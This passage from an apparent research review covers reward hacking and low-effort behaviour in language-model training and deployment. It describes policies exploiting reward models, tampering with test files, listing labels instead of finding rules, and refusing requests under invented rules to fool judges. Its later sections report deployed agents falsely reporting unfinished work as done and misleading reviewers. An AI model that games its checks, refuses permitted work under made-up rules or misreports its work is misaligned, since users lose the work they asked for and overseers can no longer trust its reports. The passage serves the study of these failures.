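If the training score rises by 2 and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4, because 40% of the training score's gain does not come from improved quality. An index above 1 means quality fell.

The policies and reward models were small open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with 1 to 2 billion parameters each. The gold evaluator was the average of two larger reward models, and it also labelled the pairs used to train the smaller ones. For the main training runs, Wang and colleagues combined a Qwen and a Llama policy with a Qwen and a Llama reward model. Both reward models ranked 79.8% of unseen pairs correctly.

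The capture index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. In one run it was only 0.07 after 50 training steps, when most of the gain was still real, and 0.39 after 600. The gold score levelled off and lost at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, so the fall in Gao and colleagues' curve hardly appeared. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a KL penalty that limited how far the policy could move. (They also found that occasional checks by the gold evaluator during training lowered the index.)

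Some of the rent would have appeared even if the policies had not learned to exploit the reward models. The two reward models' scores correlated at about 0.71 with the gold score. If the rest were random error, each gain of 1 in the training score would bring a gain of about 0.71 in the gold score, for an index of roughly 0.3. Best-of-n selection, which does not train the policy, gave an index of 0.24 to 0.37 with the same policies and reward models. The trained policies' excess over 0.3 is therefore a better estimate of learned exploitation than the full index, and it was much larger for the Llama policy than for the Qwen policy.

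### Policies supplied what the reward model scored highly

Wang and colleagues tested what the policies had learned with two sets of about 300 questions. One set was about studies, laws, novels and towns that do not exist, where the honest reply is that the policy cannot verify them. The other set contained ordinary factual questions. A model judge labelled the replies, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline case.

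| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Invented details | Left factual questions unanswered | Answered them correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | Before training | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

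The Qwen reward model scored invented details about 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations higher than honest uncertainty. Policies trained on its scores invented details about almost everything, although they had mostly done so before that training.

The Llama reward model changed behaviour far more. It gave high scores to displays of diligence, and policies trained against it typically responded to factual questions by explaining how to look up the answer. Their responses to ordinary prompts also grew longer, with the Qwen policy's average rising from 218 tokens to 847.

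Of these experiments, this one comes closest to low effort. The responses look more helpful but don't answer the question. Inability is unlikely to explain all of it, because the same Llama policy answered 35% of the questions correctly before training and 2% afterwards.

But not answering also had a benefit. The Qwen policy gave wrong answers to about 49% of the questions before training with the Llama reward model and about 12% afterward. The answers it did give were also more often right, so some of the apparent shirking may be appropriate caution.

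Reward model scores on a policy's original outputs did not always predict what the policy would learn. In the Llama policy's outputs, the Llama reward model at first scored invented details about 0.56 standard deviations above honest statements of uncertainty, yet training with that reward model cut invention from 95% to 30%. This may be because the comparison leaves out replies about where to look, which the policy learned to give instead of inventing details or admitting uncertainty.

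Sycophancy here means adopting a wrong answer that the user suggests. The gold evaluator scored sycophantic replies much lower, but neither reward model consistently favored or penalized them. Training left sycophancy about as common as before, as the theory predicts when an evaluator's J is 0.

Wang and colleagues also removed one feature at a time from finished responses and rescored them. Formatting accounted for 35% of the added rent when both the policy and the reward model were Qwen, and for at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Length was associated with another 14% to 30%, though part of that overlaps with formatting. Two evaluators with the same accuracy can therefore encourage quite different kinds of display, and a developer could not predict which from accuracy alone.

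### Gold evaluators that are also models

Wang and colleagues used no human judgements of quality in their training or main measurements. The two gold reward models had a correlation of 0.925, and model judges from an unrelated family agreed with them on about 86% of pairs. The results are therefore unlikely to depend on the quirks of one gold model.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy because models often make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with model judges. If a confident tone raises both the gold score and the training score, the capture index counts it as real quality and comes out too low. The index could also come out too high if a policy improved in a way that the gold models fail to notice.

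The other limitation is that the policies were small. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one gained less from optimization but exploited the reward model to almost the same extent. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern might not hold once models can actively manipulate an evaluator.

Wang and colleagues also examined three series of larger open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose developers had published versions from successive stages of training. The share of responses with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed flat during training with automatic checks. This suggests that preference training also encourages heavy formatting in larger models, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the responses actually improved.

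### What more preference data can do

More training data makes a reward model harder to exploit. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, and that above that number more data improved the gold score. Reusing the same comparisons four times did not help in their test.

Wang and colleagues measured the effect with best-of-64 selection, averaging over nine combinations of policy and reward model:

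| Comparisons used to train the reward model | Capture index |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 0.42 |
| 20,000 | 0.25 |
| 80,000 | 0.17 |

Selection moves a policy only a short distance from its starting point, much less than the policies moved in the training runs. The figures therefore show that more data reduces the reward model's initial errors, but not how accurate a reward model trained on more data would remain as a policy learns to exploit it.

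Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much preference data can achieve. In their model, true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes a fraction p of all possible responses relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality cannot exceed

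$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The logarithm appears because comparisons help the policy pick the best of the compared responses, and picking from a larger set has diminishing returns. The best of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 30% further above the mean than the best of 100.

If p is 1%, increasing the data from 5,000 comparisons to 80,000 raises the limit from 3.0σ to 3.8σ, or by about 26%. This is compatible with the steep fall in the capture index, which measures the share of a score gain not backed by quality, regardless of the gain's size. The formula also implies that moving the policy further than the data supports cannot raise the limit and only gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors.

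Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The gain in gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the fitted curves explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

In all three experiments, the evaluator that labelled the data also defined true quality, so more labels could only bring the reward model closer to the truth. If hurried human raters labelled the data instead and approved most of the wrong answers, as they did on the reading questions after training, more labels would mainly make the reward model better at predicting which wrong answers people find convincing.

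## Training experiments with tests, model judges and rubrics

Tests, model judges and rubrics all make mistakes. As the earlier example of polished bad outputs suggested, how those mistakes affect training depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to cause them.

### Random errors mostly slow training

Researchers create random errors by reversing some of a reliable evaluator's verdicts. Rad and colleagues did this to test their prediction that the sign of J determines whether a policy improves. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python problems for two passes through the data. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below 0.

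Gupta and Joshi report that, with the same training budget, the policy solved fewer problems when the verdicts were noisier. It solved 20.8% of problems after training on correct verdicts. With a J of 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6% when most were wrongful passes.

Plesner and colleagues tested more noise levels on Qwen3 8B, using the three-test Python problems described earlier. The model wrote 16 programs for each prompt, and with a set probability the researchers reversed every test result for all 16. After training, they scored the model on 90 held-out problems with the correct tests. The table shows the average best score over three to six runs.

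| Share of groups reversed | J | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.900 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.880 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.817 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.599 |

The losses are small at noise levels up to 30%, but there are too few runs to rule out somewhat larger losses. At 20% noise, the 95% confidence interval for scores late in training ranges from 2.9 points worse than clean training to 1.8 points better.

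Reversing a whole group is a mild form of noise. If 20% of groups are reversed, 80% of updates push the policy in the right direction and 20% push it equally hard in the wrong one. On average, the push is 60% as strong as with correct tests but still in the right direction.

Errors that hit outputs separately scramble the comparisons within a group, and they did more damage. At a 10% error rate, reversing the results of individual programs lowered the best score by 3.6 points, and reversing individual test results lowered it by 4.6. Reversing whole groups cost only 0.6 points, although J was 0.8 in all three cases. (Each of the larger losses rests on just two runs.)

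In the bottom row of the table, the score rose from 0.487 before training to 0.599, even though the policy should learn nothing at a J of 0. This is probably because the researchers left the deduction for a missing code block uncorrupted, so the policy could still learn to format its answers.

Plesner and colleagues explicitly do not advise worrying more about wrongful passes than wrongful rejections as a general rule, though Gupta and Joshi cite their study as advice to do so. In the part of the experiment that varied the two error rates separately, swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged except where the code-block deduction applies, so those results cannot show which error is worse.

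The two noise experiments show how errors affect correctness. They did not measure how much work went into the outputs, so they are not evidence that models put in less work or did more to make their outputs look good.

### Where J predicts the wrong result

Some models fail at noise levels that others tolerate. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on a share of mathematics questions. With 40% reversed, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when trained with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, although J was then 0.4, at which the theory predicts only slower learning.

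Llama-3.1-8B may be harder to train. In Plesner and colleagues' runs with correct tests, its average score peaked at 0.658 and dropped to 0.505 by the end. If training is unstable even with a reliable evaluator, a small amount of noise could ruin it, and J does not measure stability.

Training settings matter too. In experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also review, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. These runs omitted clipping, a common limit on how much one update can change a policy. In a short test, restoring clipping raised the score with random errors by about 6 points.

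Models can also do much better than J predicts. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, which have a J of 0, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Researchers disagree about the cause of this apparent tolerance of noise. Some suspect that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so the tolerance may be partly specific to Qwen models.

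### How closely injected noise resembles real errors

Injected noise is usually redrawn at random each time a prompt comes up in training. By contrast, a test suite that lacks an important case will pass the same wrong program every time, so training can reinforce that program whenever it appears. Plesner and colleagues say that their controlled noise does not model such persistent blind spots.

They also replaced the tests with a model judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early on and fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. That is far below the 0.817 reached with 40% of groups reversed, even though the small judge correctly predicted over 90% of the passing test results. Each judge was used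 in only one run, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar contrast from work by Yan and colleagues. Training with judges that were right at most 81% of the time left a policy worse than it started, whereas judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. An 81% accurate judge makes about as many errors as the 20% noise that barely affected Plesner and colleagues' policy. The comparison is rough because the tasks and policies differ, but a judge's errors do seem much more harmful than the same number of random ones.

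Some real errors behave like injected noise. The leaky test suites discussed earlier passed many wrong programs, but wrong programs did not become more common as a result. Rule-based checkers that reject correct answers mostly just slow learning, though they can leave the policy slightly worse. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting those rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

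Injected noise is therefore a reasonable stand-in for errors that the policy cannot cause, but not for the errors of most model judges, which often depend on how an answer looks.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira and colleagues put such errors into an otherwise perfect evaluator. They trained two small open models to add and subtract several long decimal numbers. The models began with about 20% of answers right and reached about 90% when trained with the error-free evaluator. The table shows the results of adding one kind of error at a time.

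| Error added to the evaluator | What the policy learned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects a common way of formatting the answer | To use another format | Delay |
| Rejects any answer in English | To answer in Chinese, or to fool the language detector | Longer delay |
| Passes answers close to the right one | To give near misses | Plateau |
| Passes any answer with a certain polite word | To add the word and mostly still do the sum | Plateau |
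| Passes any answer with a certain programming word | To write imitation code and invent its result | Collapse |

Gupta and Joshi report that the policy's accuracy reached 85.6% when it trained with a correct evaluator, stayed at 64.3% with the polite trigger word, and fell to 0.6% with the programming trigger word. The polite word is harmless in itself, but it stopped progress because the policy can no longer learn from the scores once every answer passes.

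The programming word led the policy to do less work as well as to write for show. The policy stopped doing the arithmetic and wrote something that looked like a computation, with an arbitrary number at the end. It was capable of the sums, since the same model learned to do them under a correct evaluator. But the researchers chose the trigger themselves, so the experiment shows what training can do when an evaluator has such an error, not how often real evaluators have one.

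To explain why some triggers are worse than others, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. For the set S_t of outputs that contain trigger t,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

where A* is the advantage that a perfect evaluator would give. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, so that correct ones would get +1 and wrong ones −1. If 75% of the outputs with the trigger are correct, C is +0.5. If only 25% are, it is −0.5.

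They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended on C and on how common the phrase was before training:

- Common phrases with a negative C led to collapse, because training spread a way of answering that usually failed.
- Phrases with a positive C spread along with correct answers, whether they were common or rare at first, and led to a plateau.
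- Rare phrases with a negative C died out while the policy was learning to answer correctly, and did no harm.

So a rare trigger for bad answers does not always take over the way it did in the earlier three-way example. But the phrases came from a pool that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs, so even the rarer ones were fairly common. The experiment provides little evidence about a trigger that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

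The evaluator's initial error rate did not predict how good the trained policies were. In one test, the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses by allowing them on only one side of the correct answer. The evaluator made fewer errors at first, but training produced worse policies, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Gupta and Joshi report a related experiment in which researchers built eight biases into judges that grade by a rubric. Policies began exploiting six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely connected with the task took longer to be exploited. A short training run could therefore fail to reveal an error in the judge that a policy would exploit in a longer run.

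The theory of these errors is less developed than that of random ones, but *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives the conditions under which training raises the evaluator's average score while lowering correctness.

### Collapse onto empty outputs

An empty output is the most extreme form of low effort. Li, Wu and Liu trained a policy on mathematics problems against a model judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, and the behaviour became fixed within about 170 steps. Empty outputs made up 88% of the outputs the judge wrongly passed.

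This needs no length penalty. As in the earlier example of the skipped software installation, only an attempt can fail visibly.

The collapse is also hard to reverse, because a group of empty outputs that all pass provides no training signal.

The ten runs differed only in their random seeds, which determine the outputs a policy happens to sample. Half of them avoided the collapse, so inability to do the task is not a plausible explanation for it. The other half may have collapsed because they happened to sample enough empty outputs early on. A developer who tried this judge in a single run would have had about an even chance of seeing no problem.

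In another case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a policy was trained with a judge known to accept stock phrases that normally introduce reasoning, and 94.3% of the policy's outputs became such a phrase. Both results depend on judges with a severe weakness, and Li, Wu and Liu tested only one pairing of policy and judge. Still, in both experiments the policy learned the shortcut without being taught it.

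Some training environments also let a policy put its effort into altering the evaluator instead of doing the intended task, for example by overwriting the file that contains the tests. Khalifa and colleagues found that two of eight models learned to do this through reward alone. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the policy's early attempts at tampering failed, it returned to honest work, and it later tampered successfully. This happened most readily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. In their most extreme case, the policy tampered in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

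### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a subtler way for models to avoid the requested work. Each of their logic puzzles describes several trains and lists which ones go east. The model is asked to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The evaluator checks only whether the answer labels every train in the puzzle correctly, so a model can also pass by repeating the list of eastbound trains.

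The researchers detected such lists by renaming the trains and rechecking the same answer, because a real rule still works with new names but a list of the old names fails.

They gave 1,000 puzzles to a range of finished models. The table shows the results on the hardest 250 for some of them.

| Model | Found a real rule | Passed only by listing labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 |
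| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 of 250 |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0 of 250 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 of 250 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 of 250 |

Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained on automatic checks, because none of the models in their sample without such training did it. Their comparison is less conclusive than it seems because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models, and because two OLMo models that had certainly received such training never listed labels. A later OLMo version with longer training did so 13 times in 1,000 puzzles.

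Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps with identical settings, except that one was scored on the original puzzles and the other on the renamed ones. For the copy trained on the original puzzles, scores on both versions rose together until about step 250. Its score on the original puzzles then kept rising while its score on the renamed ones levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points on a scale of 10. The copy trained on the renamed puzzles never developed a gap.

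This is close to the experiment needed to test the claim about weak evaluation, because only the evaluator changed. It also shows that early measurements can be misleading. For the first half of the run, almost everything that passed the original check also passed the stricter one, so an audit during that time would have found hardly any wrongful passes.

It is less clear whether label listing is low effort. More than 90% of the lists came from the harder half of the puzzles, and GPT-5 mini produced none at low reasoning effort but more than 80 at high effort. It also found more real rules at high effort. This suggests that the model often searched at length, failed to find a rule and then submitted something that would pass. If so, it gave no real rule because it could not find one, and it submitted a list instead of admitting failure because the evaluator would accept the list.

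The lists are better described as work done for show than as less work. Some were phrased as a general rule but named every car individually, which made it harder to notice that the rule was missing.

### Judges that reason before scoring

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no answer key, so the obvious remedy is a better judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges that write out their reasoning before scoring train better policies than judges that score immediately (*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*).

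The researchers used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as the gold evaluator. It scored about 164,000 outputs on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three small models against each kind of judge for up to 1,200 steps.

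After training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator almost equally well on a fixed set of outputs. But when non-reasoning judges were used to train a policy, the training score rose while the gold score eventually fell, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Policies trained with reasoning judges achieved very high gold scores. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters gave a better result than a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion.

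The researchers then read the outputs and found that the policies had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that prohibited it, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. This fooled the gold evaluator, even though its instructions already included a safeguard against outputs designed to win high scores.

It also fooled GPT-4.1, the default judge for the public benchmark Arena-Hard-V2. On the benchmark's creative writing prompts, a trained Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini.

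A refusal is less work, because it contains none of the writing that the user asked for. The invented rule and self-praise are display, added only to raise the score. The policies were very unlikely to be incapable of the task, since they began as ordinary assistants that could attempt a story.

The study therefore shows that reasoning judges train policies to satisfy the gold evaluator, which is not the same as making them better. A judge that closely imitates the gold evaluator may even lead a policy to that evaluator's weaknesses. In further tests consistent with this reading, judges that had not learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning lost much of the advantage, and non-reasoning judges did not produce strong policies even when given rubrics written by the gold evaluator.

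The result also weakens the usual defence of checking outputs with a stronger model. A small policy trained against a small judge learned to produce outputs that also scored well with two larger judges not directly used in its training. Reading a few outputs revealed the problem, which comparing the judges' scores would not have done.

### Rubric judges that give credit too easily

A rubric divides a vague judgement into specific questions, which should make it harder for an answer to score well just by looking good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues tested this on open-ended medical and science questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each question had its own list of criteria, and an answer's score was the weighted share of those that a judge considered met.

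Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models from different companies, not used in training, rechecked the results. Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed with it on 92% of each.

The paper reports false positives and false negatives as shares of all criteria, so its figures set only an upper limit on J. By the method used earlier for MATH-500, the weak judge's J was at most about 0.66 for medicine and 0.57 for science, and the strong judge's J was at most about 0.85 for either.

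To track how policies exploited a judge, the researchers looked at the criteria it had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Judge | Subject | Exploitation rate during training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
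| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rate could rise without any new exploitation, because the judge's ordinary mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits as genuine improvements run out. But the weak judge's scores also kept rising sharply after the panel's scores had levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern of exploitation with the weak judge.

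The researchers classified all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria with the help of a model:

- In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required points.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something that the response had left unsaid.
- In 29%, the response covered a related idea or the general topic, and the judge accepted it as the specific point.

The first two kinds of mistake are close to rewarding incomplete work, because the response gets full marks for a step or explanation that is missing. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about one-seventh as often. The mix of mistakes barely changed during training, so the policies got more undeserved credit without finding a new kind of trick.

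Rechecking every criterion with three large models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to produce the same responses without the rubric. The difference shrank while the policy was learning what the rubrics required. It followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two measures reached their best points within 100 steps of each other. The difference could help developers decide when to stop training, but it detects only lost progress on the rubric.

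### What the rubric leaves out

A strong judge cannot correct for a quality that the rubric omits. The panel's models preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the original model when they graded with the rubric. However, Gupta and Joshi report that judges who saw no rubric preferred the original model on 78.4% of prompts.

The gains were mostly in completeness and on criteria that required a response to contain something. Factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality declined. No criterion in these datasets had a negative weight, so a policy could usually add material without losing marks. Suppose a response meets seven of ten equally weighted criteria. Adding a paragraph that meets one more raises the score from 0.7 to 0.8, even if the paragraph also contains two false claims.

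Responses that met more of these criteria tended to be longer and to make more claims, so the policy was not doing less work in the sense of giving shorter or emptier answers. The result fits the multitask model better, because the policy improved on coverage, which the rubric measured, and got worse at accuracy and selection, which the rubric mostly did not measure. Some of the added material is display, because it raised the score without making the response better.

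The link between these criteria and lower quality is a correlation, and the rubric-free judges were also models, which may have their own biases. HealthBench also grades responses with rubrics, so its scores may have kept improving because it rewards the same extra coverage, rather than because the judges were wrong.

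## Reports of low effort in deployed models

Complaints that ChatGPT had become lazy go back to 2023 (Nolan, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Fortune, 2026). More recent complaints mostly concern agents, which can work for hours before anyone looks at the result. They come from ordinary use, where nobody controlled the model, the task and the evaluator, so they are better evidence that low effort happens than of what causes it.

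### Half-finished work reported as done

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research, published in April 2026, describes his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. In one case he asked Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that it used asynchronous code (which can start one operation while waiting for another) and could be interrupted at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan that included tests. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model implemented none of the interruptions and tested nothing.

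The existing tests still passed because the code they exercised had not changed. In its report, the agent called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it removed only some of them, again without mentioning the rest.

Greenblatt thinks the tests were part of the problem. They called the old functions, so removing those functions would have made the tests fail until someone rewrote them. An evaluator that relied on these tests would have scored the half-finished work above the finished work. He also suspects that earlier training had penalised agents for altering tests, a common way to cheat. If so, a penalty meant to prevent one kind of reward hacking made this kind more likely.

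In other cases, the problem was more with what the agent reported than with its effort. An agent ran a script to set up some new machines, the script printed errors, and the agent reported that the job was done. Another agent built a dataset of questions that each require several steps of reasoning, but the questions revealed one of the intermediate answers. When asked to show some of the data, the agent displayed a tidy sample without mentioning the problem. It identified the flaw immediately when Greenblatt asked if there were any issues, so inability can't explain why it hadn't mentioned the flaw earlier.

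His attempts to get complete work only partly succeeded. Opus 4.5 often ignored written instructions to be thorough. He then added a script that stopped the agent from finishing until it printed a statement that it had completed a checklist, but the agent sometimes printed the statement when it hadn't. If he set a budget or wrote anything that implied hurry, the agent gave that as a reason to stop early.

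When a reviewing agent pointed out the gap, the working agent often called the missing part future work or cited a time limit that did not exist. It was much more willing to do the work when a human user even hinted at the gap.

### Reviewers persuaded by the write-up

Greenblatt often had a second agent review the first one's work. On fairly simple projects, a reviewer told to distrust existing descriptions described the work reasonably well. On harder ones, the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. When the first agent launched the reviewer, the instructions it gave sometimes led to a milder review.

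He found that reviewers' ratings could correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. In one project, several agents worked separately on raising a numerical score, and one cheated blatantly. He asked another agent to merge their approaches and describe the differences. Its summary contained enough detail for a careful reader to detect the cheating but did not point it out, and he spent time tuning a mixture that included the worthless approach. The merging agent acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked.

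Cheating was most common on very hard tasks that no program could grade cleanly, especially when a shortcut closely resembled a legitimate step. An agent developing a way to break into a computer system, for example, may reasonably simulate some parts of the attack while working on others, but some agents presented mostly simulated results as complete successes. Greenblatt saw cheating in well over half of runs on certain kinds of task.

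These reviewers are similar to the model judges that developers use in training, so the cases make it more plausible that a judge would reward such write-ups, but they don't establish that Anthropic's judges did. Greenblatt also noticed that reviewers became somewhat less reliable when the project's agents were already using periodic reviews to decide what to work on. In effect, those agents had optimised the project against a reviewer, even though no training took place.

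He estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to the particular problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of another. Tailoring them took human judgement about what was going wrong, and he expects that general-purpose prompts and reviews would have worked less well.

### The hardest work to check

Greenblatt reports that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks, which a program cannot help grade. He expects the causes to be partly separate from those behind models' tendency to oversell unfinished work.

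This part of his account is the hardest to interpret, because a shallow argument might be the best the model can produce. Skipped instructions are easier to judge, since anyone can see that an agent left out half of a list. Asking the model to try again may not show whether it could have done better, because even experts may disagree about which attempt is better on these tasks.

### Greenblatt's explanation, and the replies

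Greenblatt mainly blames how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. He suspects that training rewarded models for skipping parts where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. The example of the skipped software installation shows the same incentive, since only an attempt could leave an error in the log. Greenblatt does not know how much of the behaviour would disappear if developers corrected the scores in their existing training tasks, because some of it could come from habits that carry over from one kind of task to another.

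He acknowledges that his evidence comes mainly from his own experience, supplemented by other people's impressions, and he gives no systematic count of runs. His tasks are harder, longer and more difficult to check than most people's, and his agents often work with no human involvement. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming where a user follows each step. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is less competent at loosely specified tasks.

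An AI company employee who replied to the Redwood Research essay agreed with much of it. He had known that models sometimes behaved this way, but now thought it was more common than he had believed. He said that models follow habits well suited to easily verified tasks and make only a superficial attempt at other tasks. He also thought Greenblatt's way of working brought out the problem more reliably than most uses do.

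He objected to the emphasis. A few years earlier, he and others had thought that models this capable might deliberately pursue harmful goals or subvert their training, but he saw no sign of that in current models. He considered learned habits less dangerous than strategies because habits are easier to detect and measure. Greenblatt agreed with much of the comment, though he was less sure about some OpenAI models. He added that he had wrongly expected companies not to release models that cheated so obviously, because he had thought the cheating would be easy to train away.

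Another commenter distinguished models that don't try from models that try and fail, and argued that the second problem could be more serious. People notice laziness because it affects even easy tasks, but both the reader and the model may believe an honest mistake on a very hard problem. On that view, removing low effort would leave many of the bad answers in place and make them harder to spot.

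### Forecasts and newer models

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that by April 2027 the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost completely gone. These estimates were for tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He was more confident of progress on models stopping early for no reason than on models overselling their work. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work.

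The difference between these forecasts follows from his explanation. Developers can train away the failures they can detect, so low effort should decline first in work that is easy to check. If it declined equally fast in conceptual work, weak evaluation would seem a less plausible explanation.

Greenblatt found that Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, mostly because it had a larger context window. He also saw it cheat much more, but he had started giving it tasks that invite cheating.

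Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, in the same period. According to Greenblatt, its system card (the document in which a developer reports tests of a model) gives a rate of about 20% for reward hacking on impossible tasks when the instructions clearly prohibit it, similar to the rates for earlier models. In the same document, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released by a significant margin. The 20% rate is relevant to false claims of success, but it doesn't show how often a model skips work it could have done, because the tasks were impossible.

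A commenter on the essay described a closer example from the system card for the next model, Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview had never started one part of a job. When the user asked why that part was taking so long, the model invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it. The AI company employee replied that early versions of Mythos Preview had rarely concealed mistakes in this way.

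The best measurement of incomplete work therefore still comes from Smyth and colleagues' file-review tests, in which agents left at least one file untouched in about two-thirds of runs. The tests provide little evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

### Eleven files out of eighty

Nolan describes a case that closely resembles those tests. A user gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, 80 files and told it to go through each one, flag the problems and fix what it could. The agent reported that it had finished all 80 and supplied a full write-up to support this. The user later found that it had opened only 11.

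Nolan heard the story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was describing the experience of a user he did not name. The article does not give the model version or the size of the files, so the agent may have run out of space in its context window. However, opening a file is well within its ability, and running out of space would not excuse the report. An evaluator who read only the report would have passed the work, but checking which files the agent had opened was enough to fail it.

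The article also notes that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible programming tasks, such as changing code that did not exist. Nobody could have made that change, so inability fully explains the failure, but the claim of success needs another explanation.

### An audit of nearly 7,000 sessions

In April 2026, a complaint on the software site GitHub said that users could no longer trust Claude with complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* connects the complaint, which came with a long statistical report, to Stella Laurenzo, who directs AI work at the chip company AMD. benvanik (2026) published a version of that report, which Claude wrote from one developer's logs, in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*.

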